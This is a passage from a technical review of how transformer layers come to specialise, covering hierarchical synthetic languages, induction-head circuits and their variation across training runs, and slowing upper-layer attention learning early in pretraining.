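| Distance back from the last token | Level of the common ancestor (ℓ) | Sentences needed | Hidden symbols this makes learnable |
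|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 341 | none |
| 2–3 | 2 | 21,845 | level 1 |
| 4–7 | 3 | 1.4 million | level 2 |
| 8–15 | 4 | 89 million | level 3 |
| 16–31 | 5 | 5.7 billion | level 4 |

Each row requires 64 times as many sentences as the one before, because going up one level adds a rule choice on each of the two branches that lead down to the tokens, and each choice has eight options. The hidden symbols lag one level behind ℓ because the token just before the last one is useful without any knowledge of parents. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) numbers the same formula by the level of the hidden symbol, so the exponent becomes 2ℓ+1 but the sample counts stay the same.

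The formula predicts the training set size at which a correlation becomes measurable, but Cagnetta and Wyart have not proved that gradient descent learns it at that size. They trained three-layer transformers on a three-level language, and the loss fell in steps near the predicted sizes. When they shortened the context to 2^ℓ − 1 tokens, the loss stopped falling after ℓ steps, so the later steps depend on more distant tokens.

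The same order appears within a single training run. Cagnetta and colleagues trained four-layer transformers, with attention but no feed-forward parts, on new sentences throughout. They tested what the last layer represented by either replacing a hidden symbol or keeping the symbol and changing only the rule that expanded it. At first the representation was sensitive only to the neighbouring token. It then became sensitive to hidden symbols at higher and higher levels and much less sensitive to the choice of rule, which shows that the network had learned to represent the symbol regardless of which tokens it had expanded into.

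The number of sentences needed also depends on the network's architecture. Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks whose connections matched the tree and which applied the same weights at every position, so a rule learned in one place worked everywhere. The number of sentences these networks needed was consistent with growth by a factor of m per level instead of m². For v = 32 and m = 8, that means 11 million sentences for the level-4 symbols instead of 5.7 billion. Networks with the same connections but separate weights at each position lost this advantage after the first two steps.

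Korchinski and colleagues show that if a network predicts its own hidden representations instead of tokens, the number of sentences it needs stays at roughly v·m³ for every level. The steep rise in the table is therefore specific to predicting tokens.

### A five-layer model on a five-level language

These results describe when a network learns each level. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) looked at where in the network each level ends up. They trained a five-layer GPT-2-style model on a five-level language with v = 32 and m = 8, using only the next-token loss. The model went through a training set of 268 million 32-token sentences four times. That is far fewer sentences than the formula's 5.7 billion, but the formula is for a network that predicts only the last token of each sentence, and this one predicted all 32.

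Its loss on the last token also fell in steps. A model that has learned the structure only within blocks of 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens can reach a loss no lower than 0.945, 0.387, 0.201 or 0.156, respectively. At four checkpoints on the flat stretches between steps, the loss was 0.990, 0.392, 0.202 and 0.156.

Cagnetta and Acevedo knew the tree behind every sentence, so they could fit the activation at each layer and position as a sum of contributions from all 63 symbols in the tree. This joint fit is stricter than a linear probe. A parent and its children are correlated, so a probe recovers 11 to 23% of the parent's variance wherever a layer represents the children. The joint fit attributes to a parent only what the other symbols can't explain.

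If each layer resolves one level, layer 1 should represent the parent of a pair as soon as the pair is complete, layer 2 should represent the grandparent after four tokens, and so on. The table shows how much of the activation each symbol explains at the layer and position where it should first appear:

| Hidden symbol | Tokens it covers | Expected layer | Share of the activation's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
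| Level 1 | 1–2 | 1 | 99.1% |
| Level 2 | 1–4 | 2 | 99.1% |
| Level 3 | 1–8 | 3 | 82.5% |
| Level 4 | 1–16 | 4 | 7.5% |

Layers 1 and 2 match the prediction closely, and layer 1 represents nothing above level 1. Layer 3 matches the prediction for level-3 symbols but also begins to represent level-4 symbols before their 16 tokens are complete. In layer 4, the level-4 symbol accounts for only a small part of the activation.

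A layer can contain information that explains only a small share of its variance. In layer 3, a probe can read one of the level-3 symbols almost perfectly even where it explains less than 10% of the variance. The finished model also has a near-optimal loss in the second half of the sentence, which it could not achieve without using the first half. The model still represents the levels, but they no longer match the layers neatly.

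Layer 5 mostly represents what comes next. At position 31, the next token explains 31% of its activation and the current token only 7%. At position 30, the next pair explains 51%. The root never explains more than 2.2%, although it would belong in layer 5 if each layer represented one level of the tree. Layer 5's focus on what comes next probably has more to do with the architecture than with the tree, because layer 5 feeds the unembedding.

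These results come from one grammar and one training run, so they can't show how much the division between layers 3 and 4 would vary with a different random start. *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* (2026) supports the general pattern. In next-token transformers trained on probabilistic grammars, the information that classical parsing algorithms use could be recovered with probes, and it emerged gradually across the layers.

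### Measuring how long a symbol lasts

Real text has no known tree to fit, so Cagnetta and Acevedo also used a measure that doesn't need one. The autocorrelation of a layer is the average similarity between its activations at two positions in the same text. Let φ_t be the activation at position t, after subtracting the mean and rescaling to an average squared length of 1. Then:

c(τ) = average of φ_(T−τ) · φ_T

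The lag, τ, is the distance in tokens between the two positions. A symbol adds to the autocorrelation at a given lag if the layer represents it in the same direction at both positions.

In the artificial language, the tree predicts how long this should last. The level-2 symbol for tokens 25 to 28 is complete at position 28 and remains useful until the larger unit ends at position 32. Measured from position 31, the last input position, it can contribute to the autocorrelation up to lag 3. By the same reasoning, the limit is lag 1 for the level-1 symbol covering tokens 29 and 30, and lag 7 for the level-3 symbol covering tokens 17 to 24. The autocorrelation should therefore drop after lags 1, 3 and 7.

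The curve for layer 4 has the expected shape, with a sevenfold drop after lag 3 and a thirteenfold drop after lag 7. The predicted codes, meaning the fitted contributions of the symbols, account for 55 to 95% of the measured autocorrelation. The percentages are lower at lags 1 to 3, where more of the activation depends on combinations of symbols that a simple sum can't capture. Each fit uses only one position at a time, while the autocorrelation compares two, so the fitting procedure doesn't guarantee this agreement.

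During training, these steps appeared one after another as the model learned higher levels. The untrained model already had some autocorrelation, which was stronger in deeper layers because untrained attention averages over the whole context and every layer adds another average. But this autocorrelation was about the same at every lag. An increase with depth is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned a hierarchy, while drops at the predicted lags are much harder to explain otherwise.

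Cagnetta and Acevedo then measured five models trained on real text. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the autocorrelation on the Pile decays more slowly in deeper layers, as it does in the first four layers of the model trained on the artificial language. But there are no predicted lags for real text, so there are no steps to check.

Much of the slow decay in Gemma comes from an average shared by all positions in a passage, which could reflect the passage's topic or style. When Cagnetta and Acevedo subtracted this average, the total autocorrelation grew through the first half of the network and then declined slightly, so the later layers don't keep building longer-lasting symbols. This fits the stages that Lad and colleagues proposed, in which the second half of a model shifts towards predicting the next token. Layer 5 of the model trained on the artificial language makes a similar shift.

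The researchers used features from sparse autoencoders as a stand-in for hidden symbols, although these features capture the activations imperfectly. They counted how many tokens in a row each feature stayed active. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the average run for a layer's 1,000 most active features grew from 1.1 tokens at the bottom to 1.8 in higher layers. When the tokens were shuffled, it stayed between 1.1 and 1.3, so the growth depends on word order. The effect is small, although some features stayed active for tens of tokens.

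Removing one long-lasting feature from a deep layer of Gemma 2 9B lowered the autocorrelation by about 3%, while removing a short-lived one had almost no effect. Part of this difference may be due to size, because on Wikipedia text the long-lasting features accounted for about four times as much of the activation as the short-lived ones. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured only the change in autocorrelation, not whether the model's predictions got worse.

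### Predicting forwards or filling in gaps

The same kind of text can produce a different arrangement of layers when the attention mask and the training task change. Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, trained two kinds of six-layer model on the Random Hierarchy Model. The causal models predicted each token from those before it, and the masked models filled in a gap using the tokens on both sides.

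Liu gave each layer a specialisation score, which measures how much its attention varies with the tokens' places in the tree. Liu concludes that causal models concentrate this specialisation in the first layer and masked models in the last.

For the causal models, that holds in only one of the two hardest tests. When rule frequencies differed from those in training, the first layer scored 0.51 and the second 0.11. When the sentences combined familiar rules in new ways, the first layer scored 0.24 and the second 0.49. The masked models were more consistent, and their last layer scored 0.51 and 0.52 in the two tests.

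The masked models were also trained to identify the root symbol. This task requires information from the whole sentence, and that alone could push the processing of the tree towards the last layer. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of having context on both sides from the effect of the extra task. Training masked models without the root task would separate the two.

The scores also don't show that specialisation is necessary for good performance. They measure attention rather than accuracy, though Liu treats the matching scores of 0.51 as a sign that both kinds of model perform equally well. The average score rose mainly in the first 5,000 training steps, while both kinds of model were still memorising sentences. In the causal models, it then fell slightly as the models began to handle new kinds of sentence. Liu suggests that the work was moving into fewer layers, but acknowledges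 that only interventions could show whether the specialised layers cause the improvement.

Liu's result for causal models looks different from that of Cagnetta and Acevedo, who found the levels spread over layers 1 to 4. Both results could hold, because they come from different measures. The first layer's attention could depend strongly on the tree and gather the right tokens, while later layers compute the higher symbols from them.

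### How far the text explains the roles

These experiments suggest that the division of labour between layers could come from the structure of the text. The text has several levels of structure, each built from the one below. Recovering the hidden symbols lowers the next-token loss, and those with short-range effects become learnable first. The network needs the lower symbols to compute the higher ones efficiently, so the layer that finds a parent has to come before any layer that uses it. The roles would then appear in the same order in every run, even though nobody assigned them and the starting weights were random.

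One way to test this is to keep the architecture and change the training text. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues did this in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (2024), using four-layer masked models and a similar artificial language. They removed the correlations that came from the upper levels of the tree and left the lower levels unchanged. They trained a model on this truncated text to identify the root, then tested it on the full language. The model was exactly as accurate as an ideal algorithm that assumes the truncated structure, so its computation depended on the text it had seen.

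When Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained a model to fill gaps in sequences generated from the full tree, attention in successive layers followed successive levels of the tree. They had deliberately given the model as many layers as the tree had levels. Cagnetta and Acevedo did the same, and their prediction assumes that a layer can resolve only one level. A five-layer model can't show whether a ten-layer model would barely use five of its layers or spread each level over two layers.

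The architecture doesn't limit a layer to one level. Attention can bring together four tokens as easily as two, and a wide enough feed-forward part could memorise what each group of four means. For v = 32 and m = 8, it would have to distinguish 16,384 groups of four tokens, compared with 256 pairs, so going through the pairs takes much less memorisation. Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) construct transformers for grammars of limited depth, using a number of layers proportional to the number of levels. Their construction shows that this many layers is enough, but it doesn't show that a trained model needs them.

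Cagnetta and Acevedo's own model seems to have broken the one-level rule temporarily. Partway through training, layer 2 had the raised autocorrelation at lags 4 to 7 that is characteristic of level-3 symbols. By the end, layer 3 had it instead. The tree may require lower levels to come before higher ones, but it apparently doesn't determine which layer handles which level.

Unlike the artificial language, real text has trees that vary in shape and rules with very unequal frequencies. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) tested unequal frequencies on one level and found that they changed the details of how the next-token prediction loss falls, but not its overall rate. Real text is also ambiguous, which may matter more. A pair in the Random Hierarchy Model always identifies its parent, but a word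 like "bank" has several meanings, so a model may need the topic of a passage before it can interpret the word, and the order from low to high levels no longer holds strictly.

The order from short range to long range has some support in real text. Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer transformers on characters from Shakespeare's plays and found that correlations weakened smoothly with distance, without steps. The amount of text needed to use a longer context grew as the 2.8th power of the context's length, so doubling the context took about seven times as much text, compared with 64 times in the artificial language with m = 8. This supports the account of what a model learns first, but it doesn't show which layer learns it.

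In the layer-swapping experiments, Sun and colleagues found that running the middle layers of Llama 2 in reverse did less harm than leaving them out, although order mattered more for arithmetic. This counts against a strict hierarchy in large models, because if every middle layer needed the finished result of the layer before it, reversing them should do more harm than leaving them out. It would be useful to try the same swap in the five-layer model. If layer 2 builds its symbols from those in layer 1, the order of those two layers should matter.

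## Copying repeated text: two layers that must work in order

Copying a repeated phrase depends on layers running in a strict order, unlike much of what the middle layers of Llama 2 do.

Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. A model can predict "Dursley" from the earlier mention even if the name never appeared in its training text. In general, the text contains A B ... A and the model predicts B. Researchers at Anthropic first described the mechanism behind this copying in small two-layer models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then studied it in 34 models of many sizes in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They define an induction head as an attention head that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one and raises that token's score. The tokens are random so that the model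 can't have memorised the sequence.

### How the copying works

At the second A, an induction head has to find the position of B. B's own token vector doesn't show what came before it, so a head in a lower layer has to add that information first. This previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and writes a copy of that token into the stream. With e_j for the vector of the token at position j, and P for the matrix that makes the copy, the stream then contains:

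h_j = e_j + P e_(j−1)

The induction head, at position t, builds its query from the current token and its keys from the copies:

score(t, j) = (W_Q e_t) · (W_K P e_(j−1))

Training makes this score high when the tokens at positions t and j−1 are the same. For the sequence A B C A, with the head at position 4:

| Position | Token | Information from the previous-token head | Matches the query for A? |
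|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | follows A | yes |
| 3 | C | follows B | no |
| 4 | A | follows C | no |

The head therefore attends to position 2. The value vector at that position carries its token, B, and the head's output raises the score of B.

The match has to score far higher than the other positions. If it scores 4 and a thousand others score 0, softmax gives the match only about 5% of the attention. With a score of 12, the match gets over 99%. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, aimed for an average score of 12 when they built such a circuit by hand.

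All the heads in a layer read the stream as it was before that layer's attention ran. If the two heads were in the same layer, or the previous-token head were in a higher one, the information that A came before B would reach position 2 too late for the induction head to use. The key there would contain only B, so the induction head would have nothing to match with A.

Olsson and colleagues found signs of a second method in GPT-2, based on its position vectors. A lower head at the second A attends to the first A and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one to find B. This method changes the query instead of the key, but the lower head must still be in an earlier layer than the induction head.

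### Could one layer do it?

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer can do this task only if its size grows at least in proportion to the number of tokens. Size here means the number of heads times the dimension of the vectors times the number of bits of precision. A two-layer transformer can do the task with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and with precision that grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

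In the proof, Alice has a list of bits and Bob knows which one he needs. They write the bits into a text, and Bob puts a marker before the one he wants. In a single attention layer, Alice's tokens and Bob's tokens contribute separately to the output, so Alice can summarise her tokens as one average vector and one total weight per head. If the model always found the right bit, Bob could recover any bit on the list from this short summary, which is impossible once the list is long enough. Adding a second layer avoids the problem because the first layer can connect each bit to the marker beside it before the second runs.

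The theorem doesn't rule out copying in a single layer of realistic size. In small GPT-2, 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit precision multiply to about 147,000, far more than its maximum text length of 1,024 tokens. Experiments suggest that training doesn't find such a solution, since one-layer models never formed induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' study. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are also enough when the model must match several preceding tokens instead of one.

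Olsson and colleagues then changed how attention builds its keys. They mixed each key with the one before it, in a proportion s that each head could learn:

new key at j = s · key_j + (1 − s) · key_(j−1)

B's key now includes information about A even without a lower layer. With this change, one-layer models became much better at using earlier text, and deeper models improved sooner in training. So copying needs two layers only because standard attention builds each key from a single position.

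### When induction heads form

In Olsson and colleagues' models with two or more layers, induction heads appeared abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In the same period, the models became much better at using context. Before the change, the loss at the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 lower than at the 50th. Afterward, it was about 0.4 lower. The new behaviour also made some predictions worse. For example, in a passage from *Harry Potter*, the first mention of "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice before.

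When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models without MLPs, almost all of this benefit from context disappeared. They had only correlational evidence for their large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar ablation in larger models that had to learn artificial token sequences from context. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed at chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads did little harm.

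The timing depends on the training settings. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of updates before induction heads appear is roughly:

updates = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Here B is the number of passages in each update and C is the length of each passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the number of passages per update cuts the number of updates by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Model size had no significant effect on the timing between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, and the timing varied little across three random seeds in the six settings that Aoyama and colleagues repeated.

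### Watching heads take on different jobs

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) followed every head in a two-layer model through about 50,000 training steps. The model had eight heads per layer, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters.

Their refined local learning coefficient measures how precisely the weights of one head have to be set. Keep all other weights fixed, and let V(t) be the volume of nearby settings of this head's weights that raise the loss by less than t. The coefficient describes how fast this volume shrinks as the tolerance t is halved:

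λ = −log2 [V(t/2) / V(t)], as t approaches 0

Suppose a head had a single weight and the loss rose with the square of any change to it. The allowed range would run from −√t to √t, so halving t would divide its width by √2, and λ would be 1/2. If the loss rose with the fourth power of the change, λ would be 1/4. If the weight had no effect on the loss, λ would be 0. When weights affect the loss independently, their λ values add up, so a head with many weights that need precise settings has a high λ.

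The volume is too hard to compute for a real head, so Wang and colleagues estimate λ from how much the loss rises when they randomly vary the head's weights. Their method assumes training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely partway through. They trust the ranking of the heads more than the exact estimates.

To find out what the heads did, they ablated each one and looked at the tokens whose predictions suffered most. They call a head a multigram head if it has memorised common sequences, such as "years ago", or sequences with gaps, such as "prevent ... from". By the end of training, the heads were distributed as follows:

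| Type of head | Lower layer | Upper layer |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | 0 |
| Current-token | 1 | 0 |
| Multigram | 5 | 6 |
| Induction | 0 | 2 |

The model first learned which tokens follow each other, then longer sequences. Previous-token heads formed next, followed by induction heads. The heads' coefficients followed similar curves at first and then diverged. When Wang and colleagues grouped the heads by the shapes of these curves, the groups matched the types in the table. In the upper layer, the induction heads had lower coefficients than the multigram heads, probably because a general copying rule takes less information to specify than a long list of phrases.

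The two heads that became previous-token heads were useful before any induction head could use them, because they started out predicting common short sequences. Removing them became more harmful in the stage when the induction heads formed. An induction head that sharpened its attention before then would have had little to match, which is one reason the timing of upper-layer attention can matter.

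Wang and colleagues also measured the coupling between layers, meaning how much of a lower head's output lies in the directions that an upper head uses for its keys. The coupling between the two layers' multigram heads first fell, then rose while the induction heads were forming. The coupling between lower multigram heads and induction heads began to fall in the same stage.

Some jobs moved from one layer to the other. At step 8,500, a lower head helped predict "ago" in phrases like "one year ago". By the end of training, an upper head did this, and the lower one handled "ago" only as a word ending, as in "Santiago". One upper head specialised in closing brackets. When Wang and colleagues blocked the information it received from the lower multigram heads, it became worse at closing nested brackets. For simple brackets, blocking this information had only a small effect by the end of training.

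*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a similar shift in transformers that had to learn labels from context. Early in training, the first-layer heads reduced the loss through their direct effect on the output. By the end, this direct effect no longer helped, and most of the reduction in loss came from the second-layer induction heads.

### What varies between training runs

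Wang and colleagues trained the same model four times. Each run produced at least one previous-token head and one induction head, but their number and position varied. The heads in each layer are numbered from 0 to 7:

| Run | Previous-token heads in the lower layer | Induction heads in the upper layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4 | 6, 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 0, 3 | 1, 3 |

A head's number is arbitrary, since swapping heads within a layer wouldn't change what the model computes. There is only one way to arrange the circuit across two layers, but there are more ways in a deeper model.

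Fittschen and colleagues examined a 12-layer model with 127 million parameters. Counting layers from 0, they found previous-token heads in layers 1 and 4 and induction heads in layers 4, 5, 7 and 8. When they removed both previous-token heads, the attention of an induction head in layer 5 to the correct position fell from 0.70 to 0.01. The induction head in layer 4 can use only the previous-token head in layer 1, because the one in layer 4 runs at the same time as it does.

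The circuit also needs the MLP in layer 0, which writes a nearly constant vector at every position. The previous-token heads use this vector to attend by position alone.

Fittschen and colleagues then copied parts of the circuit into an otherwise random model and trained it on 30 million words. They measured how much it improved over a fully random start, and compared that gain with the gain from keeping all the trained layers. Both models started with new embeddings and a new output matrix.

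| Parts copied | Share of the full improvement |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 14% |
| Layer 0 and four induction heads | 39% |
| Layer 0 and six random heads | 37% |
| Layer 0 and two previous-token heads | 64% |
| Layer 0 and all six circuit heads | 79% |

Without the previous-token heads, the four induction heads helped little more than six random ones. The two previous-token heads alone helped much more, perhaps because the model could then learn the induction heads quickly. Fittschen and colleagues wrote a circuit by hand, using measurements from the trained model but none of its weights, and it gave the full improvement.

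They also trained three models from the same random layers, with different embeddings, tokenisers and orders of the training text. The induction heads appeared in 12 places, and no two runs had one in common. When the layers had already learned the circuit from English text, the induction heads appeared in nearly the same places every time. Further training keeps an existing circuit where it is, but the exact location of a new one seems to depend on small differences between runs.

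This comparison can't show whether two runs that form induction heads in the same layer also use the same heads. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared heads by their attention patterns instead. They trained each 2-, 4- and 8-layer design 50 times and a 12-layer GPT-2 five times. Each head's closest match in another run was usually at a similar depth, though matches for middle-layer heads were more spread out. In one 8-layer design, the average similarity between a head and its best match in the same layer of another run was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth.

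Models trained with AdamW, an optimiser that steadily shrinks the weights, had more consistent heads than models trained with plain Adam, particularly at 8 and 12 layers. Both groups predicted almost equally well.

In larger models, induction heads can appear at several depths. Olsson and colleagues found one in layer 7 of a 40-layer model that also helped with translation, and another in layer 21 that mainly copied text. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model, growing it from four layers to 36 by repeatedly duplicating blocks of layers. Most of its strong induction heads came from heads that already behaved this way early in training, and duplicating the blocks had spread them across the depth of the model. How a model is built can therefore affect which layers contain induction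 heads, even when the training loss is the same.

The head that supplies the information must be in an earlier layer than the head that uses it, but the two layers don't have to be adjacent or at any particular depth.

### Does the data drive specialisation?

According to Wang and colleagues, Voss and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the parts of a network specialise ultimately because of structure in the data. The idea came from image networks whose separate branches had learned to detect different kinds of features.

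Aoyama and colleagues tested how training data affects induction heads by varying the share of passages in which a pair of tokens occurred more than once, while keeping the model and training settings fixed. More repetition led to stronger induction heads, and none formed when only 30% of passages contained such repeats. Fittschen and colleagues found that the circuit formed in models trained on English, and even in models trained on sequences of part-of-speech tags such as noun and verb, but not in models trained on an artificial language of matching brackets. All of these models had the same architecture, so the difference came from the training data.

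Wang and colleagues also found that one of their two induction heads mattered more for computer code. It formed several thousand training steps after the other, and removing it harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters the most. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that code caused the specialisation. Training the same model without code would test that.

The data can't explain everything about the circuit. The hypothesis explains well why a model learns to copy, but it explains much less about which layer does the copying. Olsson and colleagues removed the need for a second layer by modifying the keys, without changing the text. In Fittschen and colleagues' runs, the heads appeared in different places although the models learned from the same kind of text.

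### From the role of a head to the role of a layer

In Wang and colleagues' model, only the upper layer can contain induction heads, but just two of its eight heads are induction heads. The other six memorise sequences, as most heads in the lower layer do, so calling the upper layer an "induction layer" would leave out most of what it does.

A layer's MLP can have a similar mixture of functions. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, measured how well individual neurons in T5 and Switch Transformer could distinguish word meanings, recognise true facts and solve language tasks. They examined only the encoders, the parts that read the input. Different groups of neurons within a layer were good at different things. The best neurons for word meanings and facts were about equally good at every depth, while the best neurons for language tasks were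 better in higher layers. So a function can be concentrated in particular neurons without being concentrated in a particular layer.

Layers may, however, be more consistent than the heads inside them. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream after each layer's attention was more similar across runs than the attention patterns were. Different sets of heads may therefore add up to much the same result. But the researchers measured similarity differently for the stream and the heads, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The stream also includes everything from earlier layers, so its consistency doesn't show that each layer made the same contribution in every run.

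## Slowing the upper layers' attention early in training

An upper layer's attention can only match features that the layers below it supply. In a deep model all the layers learn at once, so the upper layers may settle on what to attend to while their input is still changing. In *Learning Less Is More*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) call this premature upper-layer attention specialisation. To test whether it harms a model, they slowed the learning of one small group of weights at the start of training.

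Their main model has 20 layers and 270 million parameters, and they trained it on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value for the query and key matrices in the top ten layers. These matrices determine where attention goes. Everything else, including the value matrices and MLPs in those layers, kept the usual rate.

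The slowdown ended when the lower ten layers showed signs of copying. For tokens that had already occurred in the text, Zhu and colleagues measured how much attention the lower layers gave to the most recent earlier occurrence. Once the average reached 0.005 in three consecutive evaluations, the learning rate returned to normal over the next 1% of training. This happened about 4% of the way through, after roughly 190 of 4,800 updates.

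A score of 0.005 is a weak sign of copying, since a head that spread its attention evenly over 200 tokens would give each one 0.005. This point in training is also too early for induction heads, which would appear about 16% of the way through this run if Aoyama and colleagues' formula applies to it.

### Why early mistakes in attention can last

Softmax makes sharp attention hard to correct. Let a_j be the attention weight on token j, and let u_j be how much the loss would fall per unit of extra weight on that token. Gradient descent then pushes the token's score up or down in proportion to:

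a_j × (u_j − ū)

Here ū is the attention-weighted average of u over all the tokens. The formula follows from the derivatives of softmax, which *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) gives.

Suppose a head can attend to ten tokens, and only one is useful (u = 1 for that token and 0 for the rest). If attention is even, the useful token has a weight of 0.1, and its score gets a push of 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09. If a useless token already has 99% of the attention and the other nine tokens split the rest evenly, the useful token's weight and push are both about 0.0011, so the push is about 80 times weaker. The push to lower the useless token's score is just as weak, because that token's u is barely below the attention-weighted average.

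Zhu and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the size of its recent gradients, so a small gradient doesn't always mean a small step. But all positions share the same query and key matrices, so positions with larger gradients can outweigh the ones where attention is stuck when those matrices are updated.

*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) proves that an early lead can last in a much simpler model, which has one set of attention scores, one trainable vector per token and a fixed target. Attention starts out even. The token whose vector happens to be most useful at the start gains more weight, which makes its vector learn faster. The tokens' ranking never changes, and one token eventually gets all the attention, although there are many solutions that spread it more evenly.

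Sharp attention isn't harmful in itself. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, trained one-layer models on artificial sequences in which some tokens identified the right answer and others were common to all sequences. Attention concentrated more on the informative tokens when the query and key weights learned faster than the value and output weights, and the predictions were about as good as in the reverse case. In the reverse case, the loss was already close to zero with attention only partly on the right tokens, so sharpening it could improve little. The problem that Zhu and colleagues describe requires unstable input as well as sharp attention, and these models have no lower layers whose output could change during training.

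### A better model from a slower start

Zhu and colleagues report their results as perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A model that always guessed among 27 equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 27. Over three pairs of runs, the slowdown lowered the average final perplexity from 26.80 to 26.30. The slowed models reached the normal models' final loss after 2.17 billion tokens, 13% fewer than the normal models used. They also scored an average of 0.41 percentage points higher on seven standard tests.

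The gain was smaller in a model with 0.7 billion parameters trained on 7 billion tokens. Perplexity fell from 18.23 to 18.10, again over three pairs of runs, and the token saving was about 8%. Two model sizes are too few to show whether the benefit would vanish in much larger models.

Exactly when the slowdown ended made little difference. In one matched comparison, using the copying score to decide when to end it lowered perplexity by 0.59, while ending it at a fixed 3% of training lowered perplexity by 0.51, and at 6% by 0.47. So the result doesn't depend much on whether the copying score is a good measure of maturity.

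Slower learning in general doesn't explain the gain, since perplexity rose from 26.85 to 31.42 when Zhu and colleagues halved the learning rate for every weight. This control isn't a close match, because it lasted for the whole run, while they slowed the upper layers' attention for only the first few percent. The large rise also suggests that the usual rate, 0.00025, was already rather low.

That matters because a badly chosen learning rate can exaggerate the benefit of treating some weights differently. In *One LR Doesn't Fit All*, He, Tu and colleagues (2026) used a rate of 0.001 for Llama-style models of 135 and 350 million parameters. They found that earlier methods with different rates for different parts of a model beat a single rate only when that single rate was poorly tuned. Their own method beat a well-tuned single rate, lowering perplexity from 12.96 to 12.71 at 350 million parameters.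 It too gives query and key weights lower rates than MLPs and embeddings, though throughout the model, not just in its upper half. Repeating the slowdown experiment at a higher overall rate would show how much of its gain remains.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to keep attention in the upper layers spread out without changing any learning rate. They added a penalty to the loss whenever the attention's entropy, a measure of how evenly it is spread, fell below 0.80. This raised the entropy at 3% of training from 0.62 to 0.80, but improved the final perplexity by only 0.06. In a separate comparison, halving the learning rate of the query and key weights gave a similar entropy of 0.84 and improved perplexity by 0.38. Spreading attention out therefore doesn't provide the full benefit. The slower rate also limits how far the query and key weights move while the features from the lower layers are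 unstable.

### How much the finished model depends on upper attention

To measure this dependence, Zhu and colleagues set the queries and keys of the upper ten layers to zero. All attention scores in those layers are then equal, so each head takes a plain average over the current and all earlier tokens. The table shows how much this blanking raised perplexity:

| When upper attention was blanked | Normal training | Slowed start |
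|---|---|---|
| 3% of training | 82.3 | 0.35 |
| End of training | 146.1 | 17.4 |

At 3%, upper attention in the slowed model was still almost even, with an entropy of 0.97, so making it completely even could hardly change the figures. The difference at the end is more informative because the upper queries and keys had trained at the normal rate for about 95% of the run.

The final gap between the models looks larger in perplexity than in loss. Based on the average final perplexities, blanking upper attention raises the loss by about 1.86 in the normal model and 0.51 in the slowed one. By this measure, the normal model depends on upper attention between three and four times as much as the slowed one, not eight times.

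Both models had the same architecture, training text and next-token loss. Changing a few matrices during the first 4 or 5% of training altered how much the finished model depended on the attention of half its layers. The text and architecture alone therefore don't determine this dependence.

Greater dependence doesn't mean that the upper layers do something different. In the slowed model, the same heads could do the same jobs with broader attention, which a plain average would imitate better, or lower layers could have taken over part of the work. Some of the damage may also be what Li and Janson call spoofing. The normal model's upper layers had sharp attention from early on, so later layers rarely received plain averages during training, while the slowed model began its training with something close to them. Classifying the upper heads of both models by what they do, as Wang and colleagues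 did for their two-layer model, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Why gated feed-forward parts need less help

The slowdown barely helped models built like Llama, with a gain of only 0.02. Zhu and colleagues traced most of the difference to the MLP. Their GPT-style model uses a single branch, while Llama and many other recent models use a gated MLP, in which two branches multiply each other:

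single branch: W_out · φ(W_in x)

gated: W_out · [ψ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)]

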